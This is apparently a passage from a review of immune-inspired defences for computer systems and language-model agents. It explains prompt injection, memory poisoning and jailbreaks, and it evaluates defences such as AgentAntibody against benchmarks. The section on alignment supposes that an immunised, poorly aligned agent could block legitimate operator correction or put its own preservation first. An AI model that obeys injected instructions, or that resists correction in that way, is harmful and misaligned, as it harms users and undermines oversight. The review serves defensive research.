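A shutdown test would switch off the adaptive part during normal work and again during an attack. The testers would check that existing blocks ended, that no copies of detectors remained active and that the fixed defences continued to work. They would also need to restore an earlier version of the detectors, because restarting with the same ones would bring back whatever the system had wrongly learned.

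| Control | Tested? |
|---|---|
| Frozen baseline | Partly: Glickman and colleagues tested a frozen LISYS, and Drozda and colleagues tested fixed limits behind an adaptive classifier, but neither used a baseline to look for wrongly learned tolerance |
| Central record of self | Partly: Hofmeyr trained detectors from a stored record, but not with a person correcting it |
| Human confirmation | Only with a simulated operator who made no mistakes |
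| Logged updates | No |
| Graded delays | Yes, in pH, against three attacks and in everyday use |
| Blocks that need votes and end without confirmation | No, only proposed |
| Shutdown and return to an earlier version | No |

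## Immune-inspired defences for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks such as reading email, opening files, sending messages and making payments. Whatever it reads reaches the model as text, and the model cannot reliably separate its user's instructions from text that somebody else wrote. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by putting an instruction in an email, a web page or a document so that the agent treats it as if it came from the user.

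Some injected requests are hard to recognise because, like an intruder with a stolen password, they look legitimate. Suppose a user asks an agent to handle incoming requests for a financial report, and an outside supplier emails to ask for a copy. Sending it would follow the user's instructions and use the tool the user expected. But the user may want to approve any transfer of internal documents outside the company and not have thought to say so. The agent can't infer this rule from the task, so it has to learn it some other way.

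### How AgentAntibody recognises a request

*AGENTANTIBODY* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that learns such unstated rules from the user's reactions. A language model picks out every passage of outside text that could influence the agent, including harmless ones, and reduces each to three fields: its intent (what it tries to make the agent do), its mechanism (how it tries to do this) and its effect on the user's goal. For the supplier's email, the intent is to obtain internal material, the mechanism is to present this as a routine request, and the effect is to advance the goal while exploiting the lack of any instruction about who may receive the report. The program stores names and addresses separately so that the description also fits other incidents.

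Each stored antibody has the same three fields, a list of positive conditions, a list of exclusions, a threshold and a response. After a rough search for similar antibodies, the language model scores how well each field matches, from 0 to 1, and checks the conditions. The confidence is

*C* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃)/3 × *G*

where *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ are the field scores and *G* is the fraction of positive conditions that hold. If any exclusion holds, *G* is 0. With field scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 and three of four conditions met, the confidence is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. An antibody with a threshold of 0.75 would not match, but it would if the fourth condition also held, because the confidence would then be 0.80. If the user had explicitly approved the transfer, an exclusion would reduce the confidence to 0, however well everything else fitted.

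A match triggers the antibody's own response, which may remove the passage, forbid one action, change the agent's plan or ask the user. In the example, the agent finds the report but asks for approval before sending it. Asking works like costimulation and limits the harm of a mistaken intervention, because the rest of the task continues.

A language model assigns the scores by judgement rather than by a fixed calculation such as counting adjacent bits. The model also reads the attacker's text, so an attacker could try to influence the scores, for example by claiming that the user has already agreed. Weng and colleagues did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about it and adapted.

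### What enters the library

The user can mark an action as a successful attack or as a false positive. If no antibody matched a successful attack, the program creates one from the attack. If an antibody matched but failed to stop the attack, the program strengthens its response. After a false positive, the program adds an exclusion, narrows the description or raises the threshold. When the user gives no label, a blocked action counts only as weak evidence and cannot change the response or the threshold. An unanswered alarm therefore does not delete an antibody, whereas in LISYS it would delete a detector.

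Every update must pass a validator, which is another language-model call. The validator checks that the update changes only what its label allows, and removes names, addresses and document titles from the description. After a successful attack, it also checks that the antibody would still recognise the attack in different words. Finally, it replays the labelled event. A new antibody must recognise the attack that the library missed, and a narrowed one must no longer flag the action that was wrongly blocked. If any check fails, the library stays unchanged.

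These checks are meant to prevent memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information that an agent stores and uses later. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that poisoned memories become indistinguishable from legitimate ones as the agent's behaviour adjusts to them. A network monitor can similarly learn to accept a persistent intrusion. The paper adds that an agent that keeps memories according to how much they improve its performance gradually forgets the ones that matter for safety.

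The validator tests whether an update agrees with the label, but not whether the label is right. If a user mistakenly marks a blocked attack as a false positive, the program may add an exclusion that disables the antibody for every similar attack. The replay also covers only one event. LISYS tested each new detector against days of ordinary traffic, and IBM tested each virus signature against thousands of clean programs, but AgentAntibody does not test a new antibody against a collection of ordinary tasks. An antibody that is too broad can therefore enter the library and interfere with ordinary tasks until the user complains.

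### Results on three benchmarks

Weng and colleagues used two existing benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and one of their own, LatentBoundaryBench. Across the three there were nine agents, such as a banking agent and a travel agent, and each faced 80 attacks. The researchers repeated the tests with four models. They combined security and usefulness in one score, the harmonic mean of the share of attacks that failed, *a*, and the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed despite the attacks, *b*:

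score = 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. On LatentBoundaryBench with GPT-4o-mini, the rival defence MELON stopped 96% of attacks but let the agent complete only 3.5% of its tasks, so it scored about 7%. The table gives averages over the four models. The scores for undefended agents, and some of the other scores, are calculated from the published rates.

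| | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | LatentBoundaryBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60.4% | 55.4% | 13.4% | 43.1% |
| MELON, the best rival on average | 59.8% | 41.4% | 8.6% | 36.6% |
| AgentAntibody, starting empty | 79.0% | 68.6% | 95.7% | 81.1% |
| AgentAntibody, starting with written antibodies | 80.9% | 64.9% | 98.5% | 81.4% |

In the headline comparison, AgentAntibody scores 81.1% and the best rival defence scores 36.6%. But that rival did worse on this measure than no defence, so comparing AgentAntibody with undefended agents is more informative. On the two benchmarks that other researchers built, AgentAntibody averages 73.8% and undefended agents average 57.9%, a clear but much smaller improvement.

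When the library started empty, the cumulative share of successful attacks fell from 35.0% after five attacks to 6.1% after 80. That is about 1.75 successes in the first five attacks and about three in the next 75, so most of the learning happened very early. By the end, the library held only 2.44 antibodies on average.

The researchers also tested the system with parts changed or removed. When it stored the exact text of each attack instead of the three fields, every attack on LatentBoundaryBench succeeded. When it abandoned the whole task after a match, the share of tasks completed on AgentDojo fell from 57.5% to 13.8%. Removing the refinement of existing antibodies had a smaller effect, raising attack success on AgentDyn from 11.7% to 18.7%.

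The combined score excludes tasks without an attack. On AgentDojo, undefended agents completed 82.5% of these tasks on average, while agents that started with an empty library completed 76.6%. On AgentDyn, the empty library made almost no difference, but written antibodies reduced completion from about 63% to 52%, presumably because they interfered with legitimate instructions.

### The authors' own benchmark, perfect labels and small models

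LatentBoundaryBench has 160 attacks and 40 harmless cases, split between an agent that handles documents and one that makes payments. Each attack breaks one of four rules. Without the user's confirmation, the document agent must not send internal material outside the organisation or restricted project files to people who are not on the project. The payment agent must not pay anyone new or pay an established recipient an unusually large amount. Each attack comes with a legitimate request that uses the same tool, so the agent has to refuse the attack and carry out the legitimate request.

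Weng and colleagues had two people who had not written any of the 200 cases review them all, and the writers redesigned the ten that either reviewer rejected. But the benchmark suits a system that learns from feedback. The agents never see the rules, and only AgentAntibody received feedback it could use to infer them. Each agent also faces only two rules. With three of the four models, an average of two attacks per agent succeeded, as one would expect if a single failure were enough to learn each rule.

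A fairer test would have given the other defences, or the agent itself, the same rules in plain words, such as "ask me before paying anyone new". Results from the version with written antibodies suggest this might work well. Three volunteers wrote the antibodies from general security knowledge, without seeing the attacks, and fewer than 1% of attacks on LatentBoundaryBench then succeeded, whichever model was used.

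The benchmark's scoring program stood in for the user, supplying up to ten labels of each kind per agent, and could always determine whether an attack had succeeded. Hofmeyr's experiments with LISYS likewise assumed an operator who made no mistakes. A real user may never find out that a report has leaked. Without a label, the defence creates no antibody, and the same attack can succeed again.

The agents ran on four small, inexpensive models, and the defence ran entirely on GPT-4o-mini. The benefit depended heavily on the agent's model. On AgentDojo, AgentAntibody reduced attack success from 76.6% to 7.0% with Gemini-3.1-Flash, but only from 8.8% to 2.8% with GPT-5.4-mini, which resisted most injections by itself. Larger models may therefore gain less from the defence against ordinary injections. This reasoning does not extend to unstated rules, because even a very capable model can only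 guess what a particular user would want.

### The Agent-Native Immune System

Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, propose a much broader architecture. They argue that a defence should work inside the agent's reasoning, because a filter at the edge cannot tell a harmless use of a tool from a harmful one when both look the same from outside. Their design has six layers:

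| Layer | Function |
|---|---|
| L0 | Hardware that proves an agent's identity |
| L1 | Isolation and input filters that act before the model reasons |
| L2 | Fixed rules, known attack signatures and records of usual behaviour |
| L3 | New defences that the agent generates after meeting a new attack |
| L4 | Checks on messages and trust between agents |
| L5 | Sharing of successful defences among agents |

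They call a new defence a "vaccine". It may be a written rule or a small change to the model's weights or internal activity. Before the agent adopts a vaccine, a component called the Thymus Simulator tries it on a collection of harmless actions and calculates its Autoimmunity Rate:

Autoimmunity Rate = harmless actions blocked / all harmless actions tested

The simulator rejects a vaccine if this rate exceeds a limit, typically between 0.01 and 0.05, or if the vaccine makes the agent's reasoning noticeably less consistent with its goal.

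The Autoimmunity Rate is a false positive rate, and the proposed limits are generous. An agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions a day could have 10 to 50 of them wrongly blocked. Errors also accumulate across vaccines, so ten vaccines that each block 1% of harmless actions independently would together block 9.6%. Shen and colleagues state that the combined rate of vaccines that change the weights must stay below the limit, but their printed procedure tests candidates one at a time. Vaccines can also quarantine items, but the formula counts only outright blocks, so a vaccine that quarantined every harmless action would have an Autoimmunity Rate of zero.

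Shen and colleagues report no experiments in their paper, which they describe as a conceptual framework. They list the Autoimmunity Rate among the quantities they have not yet measured on a large scale. They also adapt a standard epidemic model to describe how attacks and vaccines would spread among agents. As printed, the model's equations remove agents from the population when their vaccine wears off, instead of making them susceptible again.

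### Whether runtime immunity complements alignment

Shen and colleagues use "alignment" to mean training that gives a model the values its developers intend. They compare alignment to a constitution and their immune system to law enforcement, and call the two complementary. Part of this claim is well founded, because an agent with good values can still do harm if an attacker has corrupted its memory or tools. They cite an attack in which three planted memory records redirected an agent's choice of tools more than 70% of the time. AgentAntibody also reduced attack success on AgentDojo even with the most resistant model, which gives the claim some support.

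Training and runtime defences overlap more than the comparison implies. Some of the proposed vaccines are changes to the model's weights made by further training. Training can also teach a model to resist prompt injections, which leaves fewer for a runtime defence to stop.

The two could even work against each other. The Thymus Simulator's collection of harmless behaviour grows with the agent's history. If a badly aligned agent routinely did something harmful and nobody reviewed the collection, the simulator could treat that behaviour as normal and reject any vaccine that stopped it. A defence that protects the agent's goals might also obstruct a legitimate correction. If an operator redirected the agent without changing its declared goal, the new reasoning would lower the consistency score, much as a hijacking would. Shen and colleagues acknowledge the related danger that an immunised but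 poorly aligned agent might put its own preservation above human welfare.

A direct test would compare a model with and without alignment training, running each version with and without the runtime defence. Shen and colleagues have not run this test, so their claim remains a plausible argument about design.

### Inherited mechanisms and borrowed names

AgentAntibody inherits approximate matching and long-term memory from earlier immune algorithms, but it learns from attacks that have already succeeded rather than from normal behaviour. This makes it closer to signature detection in which the program writes its own signatures. An empty library offers no protection against the first attack of a new kind. The process Weng and colleagues call maturation has little in common with clonal selection, because the program edits one antibody at a time instead of making many mutated copies and keeping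 the best.

The Thymus Simulator is closer to real negative selection because it discards candidates that react to normal behaviour, although it tolerates a few such reactions. *Immuno-VLM* adapts the same principle to models that interpret images and text, which tend to assign unfamiliar things to familiar categories.

The clearest case of inheritance is a system by Darabi, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Resilience in Ambient Multi-Agent LLMs via Decentralized Bio-Autonomic Control*. It uses a version of the dendritic cell algorithm to help language-model agents judge one another. Each agent adds up safe, danger and PAMP signals from its dealings with another agent. When the total reaches a threshold, it calculates

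*k* = (*D* + *P* − *S*)/(*D* + *P* + *S*)

where *D*, *P* and *S* are the weighted totals of the danger, PAMP and safe signals. Totals of 5, 1 and 2 give a score of 0.5, which indicates danger. The agent then lowers its trust in the other agent and passes its opinion on to randomly chosen peers.

This version keeps one running total for each pair of agents instead of a population of cells with different lifespans. A trained program extracts the signals, which adds the learning phase that Oates recommended for the original algorithm. But the agents produce the training labels themselves, partly from sharp drops in trust, so a mistaken judgement can reinforce itself.

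When the researchers corrupted 20% of one agent's messages, performance with GPT-4o fell by 4.8%, compared with 21.6% for the best rival. In a separate test, the system identified a malicious agent in 94% of runs with the full trust mechanism and in 18% without it. Darabi and colleagues did not test the system without the dendritic cell algorithm, so a simpler way of scoring danger might have worked as well. They also admit that trust adapts poorly to change because evidence accumulates indefinitely. An agent that had behaved well a hundred times might have to behave badly about as many times before trust in it fell to one half.

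Immune memory has also inspired defences against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into producing content it would normally refuse. *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) compares a model's internal activity on a new prompt with stored examples of attacks and harmless prompts. A second model drafts a reply and a third checks it before the result enters the memory, with no human confirmation required. Average detection ranged from 74% to 94% across five models, but with prompts translated into Zulu it was between 19% and 65% for four of the five.

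Leng and colleagues' own test of the components casts doubt on the memory's contribution. The full system detected an average of 70% of attacks across six types, while a version without the memory comparison detected 71%. The memory helped against role-playing attacks but reduced detection of encoded-text attacks from 88% to 60%. Leng and colleagues nevertheless call both stages indispensable. They also report that detection improved over ten rounds of attacks when the memory could grow and stayed flat when it could not.

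*Test-Time Immunization* (2025) retrains its detector on the jailbreaks it has detected, so a false positive can become training data. The retraining also includes a fixed set of examples, which limits how far the detector can drift. *Cognitive Immunity* keeps a memory of an agent's reasoning errors rather than of attacks. Its antibodies fade unless the same error recurs, much as unused detectors die in LISYS.

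An early system, pH, gave graded responses by slowing suspicious programs by degrees. *WiP: COG-IMMUNE*, a work in progress, restricts an agent's actions more tightly as risk rises. The idea does not depend on immunology, since *NEXUS* (2026) describes a similar scheme built from fixed rules and a risk score. In that scheme, several critical violations block a plan, a single one leads to a block or a request for confirmation depending on the risk, and a medium one sends the plan back for revision.

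Other defences borrow only the vocabulary of immunology. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) applies the term "negative selection" to training in which developers show an agent known injections and penalise it for obeying them. This is nearly the reverse of the 1994 algorithm, which uses only normal data and discards detectors that match it. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* presents an "Agentic Immune System" to prevent the theft of passwords and other credentials. One of its main components monitors the model's internal activity where credentials appear, before the model produces any output. That may be a good way to stop leaks, but it is not based on detectors, clonal selection or dendritic cells.
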